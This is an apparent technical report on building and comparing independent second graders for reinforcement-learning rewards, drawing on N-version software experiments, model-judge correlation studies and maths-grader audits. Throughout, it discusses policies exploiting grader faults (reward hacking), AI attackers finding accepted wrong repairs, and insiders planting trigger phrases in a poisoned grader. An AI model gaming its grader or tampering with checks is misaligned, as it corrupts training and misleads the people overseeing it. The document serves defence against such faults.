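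The models did badly on the third problem, which asked for programs that print how often each prime number divides a factorial. Of the commercial models' programs that got at least one input right, 12% got every input right, compared with 74% of the human ones. The commercial models' programs failed more than 20% of the time on 98 of the 99 inputs. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models mishandled details such as the exact output format. Graders have many formatting rules, so a human builder could help catch this sort of mistake.

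This study's findings on programming languages conflict with those of the other two. For the number-sequence problem, pairs of AI programs with one in C++ and one in Java had a ratio of 44,378, compared with 4,790 for AI pairs drawn from all languages. However, Almeida and colleagues warn that in such reliable pools, one remaining type of fault can dominate the result. The much smaller effect that Nogueira and colleagues found, averaged over 224 problems, is probably a better guide.

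It may still be worth asking an agent to use a second programming language, because this takes almost no extra work and can force it to use a different library. For instance, SymPy is a Python library, so a grader written in Rust would normally need another way to do its algebra.

Almeida and colleagues also tried raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. This made pairs of AI programs less alike, but for the factorial-divisibility problem it cut the number of usable programs from 3,723 to 1,964. Raising the temperature had no effect on how well an AI program complemented a human one.

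The human programs in the study were written before AI coding tools were common. A programmer hired today may give most of the work to a coding agent, perhaps the same one that wrote the first grader. Hiring a human team therefore provides the benefit of pairing human and AI work only if the people work out the grader's logic themselves.

People wrote at least part of many graders already in use. Having an AI agent rebuild one of these creates a mixed pair at very little cost. If an agent wrote the first grader, a person has to write the second to make a mixed pair.

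### When the grader is itself a language model

Some graders are language models, because no short program can judge something like the quality of an explanation. A second version of such a grader is a second model acting as judge.

The nine judges that Kohli found to be worth 2.18 independent votes came from seven developers. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority opinion of 100 people. The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, whereas the majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

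Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped. The average correlation (phi) between two models from the same developer was only 0.047 higher than between models from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and the effective number of votes fell to 1.94.

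Groups of ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task. This suggests that people's errors overlap less than the models' do, but the estimate is rough because Kohli sampled from pooled answers and treated the annotators as interchangeable.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) used models to check whether a product description supports a claim such as "colour: silver". Seven models, each from a different family, were each given three prompts, making 21 judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Together, the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

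Scarinci and colleagues found a much wider gap between the two correlations than Kohli did, probably because the two studies use "same family" differently. Scarinci and colleagues compared one model with itself under another prompt, while Kohli compared sibling models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. By the effective-number formula, two prompts for one model count as 1.31 independent votes, and two models from different families count as 1.49. Panels of three judges from one family were right 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 91.8% for panels from three families.

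Unlike Kohli's panel, this one beat its best member, by about 95% to 92%. The comparison is somewhat biased in the panel's favor, because for 89% of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label as correct on the basis that the panel's majority agreed with it. In an audit of 400 such cases, an expert overturned 3%.

Model judges also cost money every time they run, whereas a grader made of ordinary code costs almost nothing to run once written. The 267,246 judgments in SynthAVE cost $290.50, or about a tenth of a cent each. At that rate, adding one judge to a training run with 8,192 verdicts per step would cost about $9 per step, or $45,000 over 5,000 steps.

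### Cheap versions still need checking

AI-written code is cheap, but checking whether it works is a separate cost. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) studied tasks from SWE-bench Verified whose tests accepted wrong repairs, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to write extra tests to block them. Rajan then ran each new test on the project's known correct repair. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on that repair, so they would have rejected correct work if used as graders.

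The defects Rajan looked into were simple. Some tests imported code from the wrong place, and in one kind of error, tests required the opposite of what the documentation described.

Having another model review the tests was not enough. A judge from the same model family decided whether each new test would block the wrong repair it was aimed at. Of the judge's yes verdicts, 61 could be checked by running the code, and 31 of those were correct. In one run the judge counted seven tasks as repaired, but only one was.

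Sonnet 4 is an old model, and only eight of the tasks actually needed repair. In later work in the same paper, newer models wrote tests for 324 wrong repairs in another dataset. Rajan ran the tests on both the wrong and the correct repairs, and for 290 of the 324, a test failed on the wrong repair and passed on the correct one. Checking a rebuilt grader in the same way requires a set of outputs whose correct verdicts are already known, and a person has to establish many of those verdicts.

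A run of the repair process cost $3.60 in model fees, far less than repair by people. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks, about 50 minutes each. After that work, an AI attacker still found accepted wrong repairs in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

Rajan also found two silent faults in the surrounding scripts. One script read the wrong repairs from a file that a later run had regenerated, so 19 of the 20 target texts used in three runs of the process differed from the intended ones. A lab that launches several coding agents from one script could have the same problem. If the script passes on an outdated specification, every agent that follows it will build the wrong grader, whatever model it uses.

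### Weighing the options

The best builder for independence from honest mistakes may be a poor choice for independence from an attacker, and vice versa.

| Second builder | Cost | Overlap in mistakes | What one attacker would need to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model again | A few dollars, plus checking | High, even with a new prompt | The model, or whoever runs it |
| Another model family | A few dollars, plus checking | Lower, but still far above chance | Both models, or whoever runs both |
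| Second human team | Days of skilled work, and more after each change to the specification | Well above chance in the 1986 experiment | Someone in each team, or a shared repository or administrator |
| Second supplier | A contract, with no published prices for this work | Unmeasured, and likely to depend on who or what writes the code | Both companies, or a tool they share |
| One human version and one AI version | One human version, plus a few dollars | Lowest in two of three contest problems | The human builder and the model, or whoever manages both |

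For ordinary bugs, the obvious first step is to have the strongest available model from another family rebuild the grader. This costs so little that even a modest chance of exposing a serious fault justifies it. A human rebuild makes most sense for a grader that will score many training runs or has complicated formatting rules.

A different model family offers less protection against deliberate tampering. An engineer who starts both agents, supplies both specifications and collects both programs can alter both graders. An intruder in a shared cloud account could do the same. Scarinci and colleagues reached all seven of their model families through a single Amazon service, so an intruder there could have changed all 21 verdicts.

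A second supplier separates the people and the accounts, which makes it the strongest single option in the table against an insider. It may do little about honest mistakes if both suppliers use the same coding agent. Similarly, Garcia and colleagues found that operating systems from different organisations shared many flaws when their code had a common origin. The buyer therefore needs to know which models and libraries each supplier uses. Asking the second supplier to use a different model family covers both risks, and the extra cost is mostly the contract.

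A model from the policy's own family is a poor choice for building either grader, because related models are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a policy tends to confuse the circumcircle with the smallest enclosing circle, and a model from the same family writes a grader that checks geometric constructions. If the grader makes the same error, it will reward the policy's wrong answers from the first training step.

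## Writing the brief and keeping the builders apart

When a laboratory has someone build a second grader for the fractions tasks, the specification should start from what the laboratory wants to reward, and preferably someone other than the first grader's author should write it. Describing what the first grader's code does is the quickest way to produce a specification, but it turns every bug into a requirement. If the code takes the first number anywhere in the output as the answer, the description will probably include that rule, and the second builder will implement it.

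### What to settle and what to leave open

Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, wanted the specification to state the required behaviour completely and unambiguously, while leaving builders the widest possible choice of how to achieve it. Omissions and ambiguities are likely to cause related faults even when builders work separately. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes tests of twenty programs, in which seven of the 61 distinct faults appeared in similar form in several programs. Most of the seven were trivial, but the two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification.

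For a maths grader, the author has to settle at least these points:

- Which forms count? The answer 1/2 could appear as 2/4, 0.5 or 50%.
- How close must a number be? 0.333 is near 1/3 but doesn't equal it.
- Does a unit matter, as in "0.5 hours" for a task that asks for minutes?
- Which answer is final if the output has two boxes?
- How long may the grader spend on one rollout?
- What should it return if it can't read the answer?

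Some gaps are easy to miss. A policy could put the question, 3/4 × 2/3, in the box, and two graders that do algebra might both accept it because it equals 1/2. A harmless-looking rule to ignore spaces would turn the mixed number 1 1/2 into 11/2.

When a grader fails to read an answer, the outcome should depend on the cause. If the policy wrote no readable answer, the grader should reject the output. If the grader crashed or ran out of time, it should report an error rather than record a 0, which would introduce the bias that *Avalon-M1* warns about.

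Avizienis also wanted the specification to state the points at which to compare the versions, which differences to ignore, and how to respond to every outcome, including a lack of agreement. These rules can restrict the builders too much. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* mentions a 73-page specification in a design language for programs that averaged 300 lines. In the UCLA and Honeywell study, programmers who received an algorithm as a figure generally implemented it from top to bottom, so an error in the figure would appear in every version that followed it.

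In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) are less worried about comparing internal values that any sensible program would have to keep anyway. The extracted answer is one such value, since every maths grader has to find it. Asking builders to report it therefore restricts their design choices only a little, whereas telling them which patterns to search for would restrict those choices a lot.

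A second version isn't always worth commissioning. Avizienis thought that if a function has an obviously simple specification, it might be better to test one program thoroughly or prove it correct. A grader whose answers are always single integers is probably simple enough for this approach.

### What to share and what to withhold

The second builder should not see the first grader's code. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a shared idea of the best way to divide up the program, even a good one, makes the later work more alike. The first grader's author is a poor choice of second builder because people tend to remember how they first saw a problem and repeat their mistakes. If the second builder is an AI agent, it needs a fresh session and a working directory that doesn't contain the first grader.

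The first grader's verdicts should stay hidden too. A builder who can see them will be tempted to adjust the new grader until the two agree, which reproduces the first grader's bugs even if no code is shared.

Builders need to know the format of the answer key, but a few invented examples are enough to show it. The key itself needs a separate check, because both graders will use it.

In coding tasks, the tests serve as the answer key. Suppose the task is to sort a list, and the tests use the lists [3, 1, 2], [5] and []. A rollout that removes duplicates before sorting passes all three tests, although it turns [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2]. A second grader with a new harness but the same tests will also accept it, so the graders' agreement is no evidence that the program handles duplicates correctly. The second builder has to write new tests from the task description. One option is to run the program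 on random lists and check that each output is in order and contains every item as many times as the input did.

A shared test can cause the same fault in separate programs, as it did in the reactor protection experiment PODS. The teams finished with programs they considered perfect. Bishop reports that in the repeat, called STEM, researchers compared these programs with newer ones and found a fault that the originals shared. An incorrect acceptance test had caused it.

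The second builder should avoid the libraries the first grader uses for extraction and comparison, but can safely share libraries that don't affect the verdict. A written rounding rule can replace a shared comparison function like the one in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment. Knight and Leveson let their students consult any textbook or mathematician, since separate companies would also use the same references.

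### Answering questions

Answers to builders' questions can carry one builder's ideas to another. Knight and Leveson answered questions only by email, so that nobody would let a hint slip in conversation. *A Second Generation Experiment in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Knight, 1986) includes a stricter draft procedure that Knight and Kelly wrote for the NASA experiment. Programmers would attend three introductory presentations without asking anything, a rule that Knight and Kelly acknowledged "seems a little extreme". After that, they would send their questions by email, and the experimenters would review and log each one.

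Written answers can still spread ideas from one builder to another. In the NASA experiment, the coordinators sent every question and its answer to all the programmers, which Littlewood and Strigini note risked spreading one programmer's view of the problem. Suppose a builder asks, "If there are two boxed answers, should I take the last one?" Other builders who read the question may start to see taking the last one as the natural solution.

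Littlewood and Strigini suggest that project managers answer the builder who asked a question, then decide whether the specification needs to change. If it does, every builder receives the new rule, such as "Reject an output whose boxes contain different values", without any hint of the question that prompted it. If the builder misread a clear rule, the other builders don't need to know.

For a grader, one coordinator who builds neither version can do this. The coordinator should keep all the messages, as Avizienis recommended, so that an investigator can look for leaks if two versions later have related faults. Builders should also confirm that they received each revision. In the UCLA and Honeywell study, versions shared only two specification faults, which Bishop traces to illegible text and a failure to act on a revision.

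When teams ask many questions, the specification is usually poor. NASA's teams asked an average of 150 questions each, compared with 11 in Lyu's later experiment with Rockwell. Boeing gave questions as its main reason for not using diverse software in the 777. On an earlier project, the 7J7, discussions between developers and the people responsible for the requirements had "irreparably undermined the independence of the three teams".

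Littlewood and Strigini think Boeing may have drawn the wrong conclusion. Scrutiny by three teams presumably improved the requirements and therefore every version, making the whole system more reliable. Commissioning a second grader can improve the brief in the same way, before anyone runs the grader. If the builder asks whether 50% counts as 1/2, the laboratory may discover that it never decided.

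The coordinator tests each finished version on outputs with known verdicts, using a different set for each builder, as in the 1986 experiment. The NASA draft required programmers to keep revising a failed version until it passed, and to record every changed line and repeated test.

The builders should stay separate after delivery. If two versions share a fault, Avizienis recommends writing a specification for removing it and having separate teams make the repairs. Otherwise, one person's fix ends up in both graders, along with any new mistake in it.

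### Different methods, languages and specifications

Littlewood and Strigini regard simply keeping the builders apart as the most important measure, and would add any others that are cheap and have no obvious drawback. They favour using different algorithms wherever the problem allows, which is the most promising way to get the low covariance that Littlewood and Miller described.

For algebra tasks, the two graders can use clearly different algorithms. If the key is x² + 2x + 1 and the rollout ends with (x + 1)², one grader can subtract the two expressions and simplify the result to 0. The other can substitute numbers and find that both expressions equal 9, 36 and 4 at x = 2, 5 and −3. The first grader may reject a right answer that it can't simplify, and the second may accept a wrong answer that happens to match at every number it tries, but either mistake always makes the graders disagree.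 The second grader should choose its numbers at random to make accidental matches less likely.

The case for different programming languages is weaker. Bishop found that the language affected how many faults programmers made but had little to do with which faults they shared. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) cites a study of over 36,000 contest programs in which using different languages did make programs more diverse. For instance, programmers were more likely to get a loop wrong in C than in Pascal. An unsuitable language can also do harm. Littlewood and Strigini describe an experiment in which programmers who had to write a control program in Prolog, a logic language, ended up using it to imitate an ordinary one.

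A shared specification can mislead everyone, but using separate specifications may not prevent related faults. Kelly and Avizienis tried three specifications, written in the formal language OBJ, a semi-formal design language and English. Programmers used them to write 18 versions of an airport scheduling program, and these versions contained 21 related faults. Knight and Leveson objected that one person had written all three specifications, so only the notation was independent. PODS used two specifications, but the faults its comparison revealed still came from the requirements.

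Bishop concluded that fairly formal notations reduced omissions and ambiguities, but that the value of routinely using several specifications was less obvious. Littlewood and Strigini likewise found no clear reason to expect different notations to add much to separate development. Two specifications may also require different behaviour, in which case graders that correctly implement them will disagree.

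A second reading is more useful before anyone starts programming. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which Ramamoorthy and colleagues mathematically checked two independent specifications for consistency, so that they could repair faults before those faults reached the programs. A laboratory could do something similar by having two people separately mark the same 50 awkward outputs as right or wrong. After settling their differences, one of them would write a single specification for all the builders.

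### Two versions or three

Comparing two versions can reveal a disagreement but can't show which version is right. That is enough if the system has a safe action to take when they disagree. Bishop compares a pair that stops on any disagreement with a trio that votes. If each version has probability p of being free of faults, and all faulty versions fail alike, the pair is safe with probability 1 − (1 − p)² and the trio with probability p²(3 − 2p). For p = 0.75, these probabilities are 94% and 84%. The difference is 2p(1 − p)², which is never negative, so the pair is always at least as safe as the trio under these assumptions.

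Industry often uses pairs in this way, as the Swedish railways and the Airbus A310 did. The later A320 has two types of flight control computer, each with one program for control and another for monitoring, for a total of four programs. Ashmore and colleagues explain that if the outputs of a computer's two programs differ by more than a threshold for long enough, the system isolates that computer and another takes over.

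By December 1992 the A320 had flown 1.5 million hours. Once in that time, an air-conditioning failure and a batch of components that could not stand the heat disabled both computers of one type, and the other type took control. A computer can safely stop only if something else can take over. In 2020 all three primary flight computers on an Airbus A330 failed at almost the same time on landing in Taipei, and the crew stopped the aircraft about 30 feet before the end of the runway.

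Airbus did not treat the different programs as a reason to put less work into each one. The aviation standard DO-178C also presents dissimilar software as additional protection, because its benefit usually can't be measured. A laboratory should therefore test its first grader as thoroughly as if there were no second.

A safe state is easier to reach in training than in an aircraft, because the laboratory can exclude a disputed rollout from the update and save it for a person to examine. Two versions of the grader are therefore a sensible default. A third makes sense if the laboratory can't do without the disputed rollouts, or if it needs to outvote a poisoned grader as well as expose it.

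### A brief for the fractions grader

This brief assumes that the first grader uses SymPy and math-verify. The rules have numbers so that builders can refer to them in questions.

1. Write a program that decides whether the final answer in a rollout equals the reference answer.
2. The input is the text of the rollout and one reference answer, which is a whole number or a fraction, such as 1/2.
3. Return "accept", "reject" or "error", the extracted answer as a fraction if there is one, and a short reason.
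4. The final answer is the content of the box. Reject an output that has no box, or whose boxes contain different values.
5. Allow whole numbers, fractions, mixed numbers, decimals that end, and percentages, with or without a minus sign. Thus 2/4, 0.5 and 50% all match 1/2. Ignore spaces at either end.
6. Reject unfinished arithmetic such as 3/4 × 2/3, and any box that contains words, units, several values, a zero denominator or more than 50 characters.
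7. Compare exact values, with no tolerance. 0.333 does not match 1/3.
8. Take at most one second per rollout. Return "error" if the program runs out of time or can't read the reference answer.
9. Never run any part of the rollout as code. The verdict must not depend on the date, the machine, the network or earlier rollouts.
10. Choose your own language, structure and method, but do not use SymPy, math-verify or any code from our repositories.
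11. Do not look for other graders for these tasks or discuss your work with anyone who has built one. Send questions to the coordinator in writing.
12. Deliver the source code, your own tests, a list of all libraries and AI models used, and the full history of the work, including agent transcripts.
13. We will test the program on 200 outputs that you have not seen, and tell you which ones it gets wrong.

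### Telling a rebuild from a copy

Honest builders often make the same mistakes on hard inputs, so shared mistakes of that kind are weak evidence of copying. Shared choices that neither the brief nor the problem explains are much stronger evidence. An auditor can check the following:

| Evidence | Suggests a copy | Suggests a real rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Access records | The second builder opened the first grader's files | Separate accounts, with no access to those files |
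| History of the work | Finished code appears all at once, with no transcript | Drafts, failed tests and repairs |
| Names, comments and constants | The same odd choices in both programs | Similarities only where the brief requires them |
| Libraries, including indirect ones | The same code extracts or compares answers | Different code for both jobs |
| Questions | None, yet unclear rules have the same unusual solutions | Questions whose answers explain the code |
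| Wrong verdicts | The same slip on easy inputs | Few in common, mostly on hard inputs |
| Builders | The same person or AI model did both jobs | Different people or model families |

The owner can also plant a harmless oddity in the first grader, such as an unused constant of 8,191. If the same constant turns up in the second grader, its builder almost certainly saw the first one. The constant's absence is much weaker evidence of independence, because a coding agent can quickly rewrite a copied program until nothing looks the same. Without a match, the auditor has to rely on the access records.

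## Comparing the graders and reading their disagreements

Once the second grader has passed its own tests, the laboratory can run both graders on the same outputs and study where they differ. The work has five steps:

1. Collect rollouts from training, rewritten answers whose correct verdict is known, and deliberately awkward outputs.
2. Run every grader on every input. Record "accept", "reject" or "no verdict", along with the extracted answer.
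3. Group the disagreements by cause.
4. Have a person settle a sample from each group, plus a sample of the agreements.
5. Repair the code or the specification, then repeat the comparison on new inputs.

Most of the expense is people's time in steps 3 and 4.

### Choosing the inputs

Stored rollouts show what the policy actually writes. They should come from the whole training run, because the policy changes and a comparison limited to early rollouts would miss that. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that worked without reference answers and caught 68% of a weak model's wrong outputs but only 17% of a stronger model's. They also mention a policy that learned to answer in Chinese because its grader rejected English.

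With rewritten answers, the tester knows the correct verdict in advance. If the key is 1/2, every grader should accept 2/4 and reject 3/2. Unlike stored rollouts, these tests expose an error even when both graders make it.

*AfterVibe* (2026) describes a similar approach for coding tasks, which runs each task's checks on the code from before the requested change and on code from which a language model has removed about half of the change. A grader that accepts either isn't checking for the work the task requires.

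Ray generated awkward outputs to test known weaknesses in graders. These include contradictory final answers, numbers written as words, and programs that print the expected result instead of returning it.

A laboratory can also compare a grader with itself by rewriting an answer in an equivalent form and grading it again. In work that Knight reported in 1987, Ammann and Knight took launch interceptor programs that had failed, moved the radar points very slightly and ran the same programs again. With up to three reruns and a displacement of 0.01, four of seven faults no longer caused any failures, but another still caused 94% as many as before. These figures assume a perfect test for recognising a wrong output. Rewriting can reveal that a grader accepts "1/2" but rejects "1/2." without the need for a second builder, but it can't reveal a wrong rule that applies to every form of the answer.

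### Xin's audit of four maths graders

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, the audit of maths graders that Gupta and Joshi cite, Xin (2026) tested four graders on rewritten answers. Two were configurations of math-verify, one for plain expressions and one for LaTeX, the typesetting language that models usually use for maths. The third, strip-string, tidies the text of the two answers and compares them. The fourth, sympy-cascade, tries an exact text match, then a numerical comparison, then algebra.

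Xin applied 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts. The table covers rewrites that keep the meaning, so every grader should have accepted all of them. Xin scored each grader only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle.

| Grader | Rewrites scored | Returned a verdict | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| strip-string | 28,570 | 100% | 95.2% |
| sympy-cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
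| math-verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 100% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 100% | 53.8% |

The 41-point spread depends partly on the choice of answers. Xin wrote 2,000 of them to cover rare forms such as sets and intervals. Without those, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, and sympy-cascade moves slightly ahead of strip-string. Real policies also don't produce these rewrites at equal rates, so none of the percentages is an error rate for training.

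Spaces, line breaks and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of math-verify's wrong rejections in the LaTeX configuration and 74.1% in the other. Adding a full stop to a correct fraction made both configurations reject it.

The 49.9% disagreement between the two configurations amounts to about 15,600 of 31,266 rewrites. Whitespace was not the main reason. Xin's counts for each category imply roughly this breakdown:

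| Kind of rewrite | Disagreements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Forms that the plain configuration doesn't claim to handle, mostly fractions in another notation or not in lowest terms | 7,300 | 47% |
| Spaces, line breaks and punctuation | 5,500 | 35% |
| Markers for LaTeX's maths mode | 2,400 | 15% |
| Fractions changed to decimals or back | 300 | 2% |

Nearly half the disagreements arose from using the plain configuration for a job it was never meant to do. Fixing the whitespace handling would not resolve any of them.

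Xin's figures also show why a missing verdict needs its own label. On 3,967 rewrites, sympy-cascade crashed or timed out, and the totals imply that strip-string rejected practically all of these, including every set and every unreduced fraction. When both graders returned a verdict, they disagreed only 0.4% of the time. If the harness recorded each missing verdict as a 0, the two would appear to agree on more than 99.5% of the rewrites while both rejecting nearly 4,000 correct answers. The correlation between their failures (phi) would be about 0.98. The LaTeX configuration of math-verify accepted about 93% of the same 3,967 rewrites, so adding it would have exposed most of these wrong rejections.

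### A tolerance that grows with the answer

The sympy-cascade grader has the off-by-one fault because its numerical step accepts any answer within one part in ten thousand of the key. For a key of 500, it allows an error of 0.05, so 501 fails. For a key of 10,000, it allows an error of 1, so 10,001 passes. For a key of 1,000,000, it accepts anything from 999,900 to 1,000,100.

Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. Sympy-cascade correctly rejected all 1,081 with keys below 10,000 but wrongly accepted the other 206. The other three graders rejected every off-by-one answer, so pairing sympy-cascade with any of them turns each false accept into a disagreement. Sorting those disagreements by the size of the key would show the threshold.

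This fault could easily matter in training. A policy that counts both ends of a range when it should count only one gets an answer that is one too large. This grader would reward that mistake on every counting task with a large enough answer.

The comparison exposes the fault only if the test set includes near misses on problems whose answer keys are large numbers. The meaning-preserving rewrites, on which strip-string and sympy-cascade almost always agreed, couldn't have revealed it. The fault would also have stayed hidden if the second builder had chosen the same tolerance, so whoever writes the specification should work out what the tolerance allows for the smallest and largest keys.

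### A lenient grader and a strict one

Ray studied pairs of graders, one deliberately faulty and one strict, on simple arithmetic, tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to another program) and short Python functions. The strict graders accepted no wrong outputs, while the faulty ones accepted 83.2% of the wrong arithmetic outputs, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs.

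Reading the disagreements helped identify specific repairs. Requiring a marked final answer cut the faulty maths grader's false accepts from 100 out of 120 to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers then made no difference, but a stricter numerical comparison removed the remaining 28.

Ray also made more tests by altering outputs that only the faulty grader had accepted. After one round of this, the faulty grader accepted every new output and the strict one rejected them all. A disagreement is therefore a good place to start when finding out how far a fault extends. When Ray drew from a fixed set of templates, 94 of 100 searches needed at most two attempts to find an output that fooled the faulty maths grader.

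These results are close to a best case. Ray wrote the strict graders as the reference, planted the bugs and designed the test outputs, so the strict graders' perfect record shows only that they handled the cases they were built for. In practice, a second grader has unknown mistakes of its own. The tasks were also very simple, such as adding numbers or reversing a string, and no language model was trained.

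A grader's strictness can be misleading too. Ray ran jsonschema, an existing checker of structured data, on 80 faulty tool calls. It accepted none, which looked like a perfect score, but it couldn't parse any of them and so gave no verdicts.

### Correct graders can disagree

Some disagreements don't come from a fault in either grader. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so programs that calculate the same quantity in different ways can get very slightly different results. If the results fall on opposite sides of a threshold, the programs make opposite decisions. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that nobody can guarantee consistent decisions in this situation.

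Suppose a physics task accepts answers within 0.1 of the key. The key is 0.3 and the policy answers 0.4. One grader subtracts the key from the answer, gets 0.10000000000000003 in standard double-precision arithmetic, and rejects the answer. Another grader adds 0.1 to the key, gets 0.4, and accepts the answer. Both are reasonable implementations of the rule.

Rounding before the comparison only moves the threshold. For example, rounding to two decimal places turns 0.12499 into 0.12 and 0.12501 into 0.13. Exact fractions avoid the problem, and the brief for the fractions grader requires them. For tasks that need approximate arithmetic, the comparer can mark a disagreement as borderline if the answer is within, say, one part in a billion of the threshold. With a wider margin, it could also mark disagreements caused by real faults as borderline.

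Time limits create a similar threshold. An algebraic comparison that takes 0.99 seconds may finish on one run and time out on the next, so any disagreement that involves a timeout is worth rerunning before a person reviews it.

### Settling a disagreement

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives examples in which three rule-based maths graders and the language model o3 reached different verdicts. They call for different repairs:

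- The key was f(x) = 2x and the policy put exactly that in a box. One script rejected it and the other three graders accepted it. The script needs fixing.
- The key listed ten integers, and the policy put five in one box and five in another. Two graders accepted this and two rejected it. The specification has to say whether an answer may be split between boxes.
- The key and the answer were both formulas with conditions attached, one using a symbol that the other expressed in words. Whether they match depends on the task's definition of the symbol. A grader that sees only the key and the answer cannot work this out, so the laboratory should rewrite the key or drop the task.

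The person settling a disagreement should see the task, the specification and the output, but not the graders' verdicts. Otherwise they may be tempted to side with the grader that has been right more often.

*DISCERN* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific work, uses a similar procedure. A conventional program assigns the main grade, and a language model works out the grade again from the same files. A person then settles every disagreement and records the ruling in a ledger, which has 30 rulings for GPT-6 Astra. The person checks the language model's stated reason against the written rubric, because language models can invent requirements. Graders made of ordinary code should also return a short explanation with each verdict, so that a person can check their reasons.

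A ledger saves work later because settled cases can become tests for future versions of both graders, and an investigator can look up how people resolved the same ambiguity before.

### How harmless disagreements hide a harmful one

A hypothetical training run has 100 steps with 8,192 rollouts each, or 819,200 in total. The graders disagree about formatting on 2% of them, which produces 16,384 harmless disagreements. One rollout in 100,000 contains a trigger that makes the training grader accept a wrong answer. The second grader always rejects these answers, which adds about eight harmful disagreements.

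Someone who reads 200 randomly chosen disagreements has about a 9% chance of finding at least one of the eight. A 95% chance would require reading about 5,100, which would take 170 hours at two minutes each. The laboratory will therefore probably miss the fault, even though the second grader caught it every time.

Grouping the disagreements by cause solves most of this. Suppose the first 50 cases show that three formatting rules cause 99% of the harmless disagreements. After somebody fixes those rules and reruns the graders on the stored rollouts, about 164 harmless disagreements and the eight harmful ones remain. Reading all 172 takes less than six hours.

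Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) likewise note in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* that frequent compiler bugs can mask "tricky, one-in-a-million bugs", so they preferred to work with developers who fixed the easy ones quickly.

Exploitable errors are cases where the grader used for rewards accepts an output and the other grader rejects it, so reviewers should read those disagreements first. A group of them that grows during training deserves attention even if it is still small, because reinforcement would make an exploit more common. A harmless formatting habit can spread in the same way, so someone still has to read the examples.

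Random samples are a poor way to find small groups, but they are still needed because automatic grouping can put cases in the wrong group. For example, a program might put a rollout with a secret phrase in the whitespace group because it also ends with an extra line break. Reading a few random cases from every group, including the boring ones, gives some protection against that.

### How many comparisons it takes

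Before anyone can read a harmful disagreement, the trigger has to appear. If it appears in a fraction q of rollouts, the chance that it is absent from n independent ones is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q.

If a trigger occurs in one rollout per million, it takes about three million comparisons to have a 95% chance of encountering it. An appendix by Brilliant and Knight in Knight's 1987 report gives the exact figure as 2,995,730.

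That is enough if the second grader always gets the triggering outputs right. Brilliant and Knight also considered a fault that partly overlaps with one in the other version. Let r be the share of the first fault's failures on which the second version gives the same wrong output. For graders, which return only a verdict, that means any failure they share. In the worst case, the tester has to wait for an output on which only the first grader fails, so

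n ≈ 3 / (q(1 − r)).

The table uses this formula.

| Frequency of the trigger | No overlap | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 60 million | 300 million |

At 8,192 rollouts per step, 300,000 comparisons take about 37 steps and 30 million take about 3,660. Running the second grader on every rollout is therefore a realistic way to find quite rare triggers, though the policy may already have earned rewards from them by then.

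Overlap causes little delay until it is nearly complete. At r = 0.5, the wait doubles. The wait can also be shorter than the table shows, because the second grader may have failures of its own that lead someone to repair it, and it then catches the faults it used to share. If the two faults are equally frequent, the average wait at r = 0.9 is 5.5 times as long as with a perfect second grader, rather than ten times. At r = 1, the faults always coincide, so comparing the graders reveals neither.

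Reading only some of the disagreements has the same effect as making the trigger rarer. In the earlier example, someone who reads 200 of about 16,400 disagreements sees 1.2% of them. To have a 95% chance of reading a harmful case at that rate, they need about 80 times the number of rollouts in the table.

Targeted tests can avoid most of this waiting. Once someone thinks of trying 10,001 against a key of 10,000, a single comparison reveals the tolerance fault. Testers can find a saboteur's secret phrase this way only if they guess it.

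### Compiler testing as the favourable case

The most encouraging results for comparison come from compilers. Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their printed output. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. In one case, a patched version of GCC compiled a comparison of 1 and 255 into code that treated 1 as larger.

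Yang and colleagues found that every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without a warning, but they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They contrast this with Knight and Leveson's results and suggest that most of the bugs were deep inside the compilers, where each compiler represents programs in its own way.

The absence of matching wrong outputs in this experiment is less reassuring for graders. A Csmith program prints a checksum, a number calculated from the values of its variables, so two faulty compilers can fail on the same program and still print different numbers. The compilers may therefore have failed together without producing a match. If they had given accept-or-reject verdicts instead, every joint failure would have matched.

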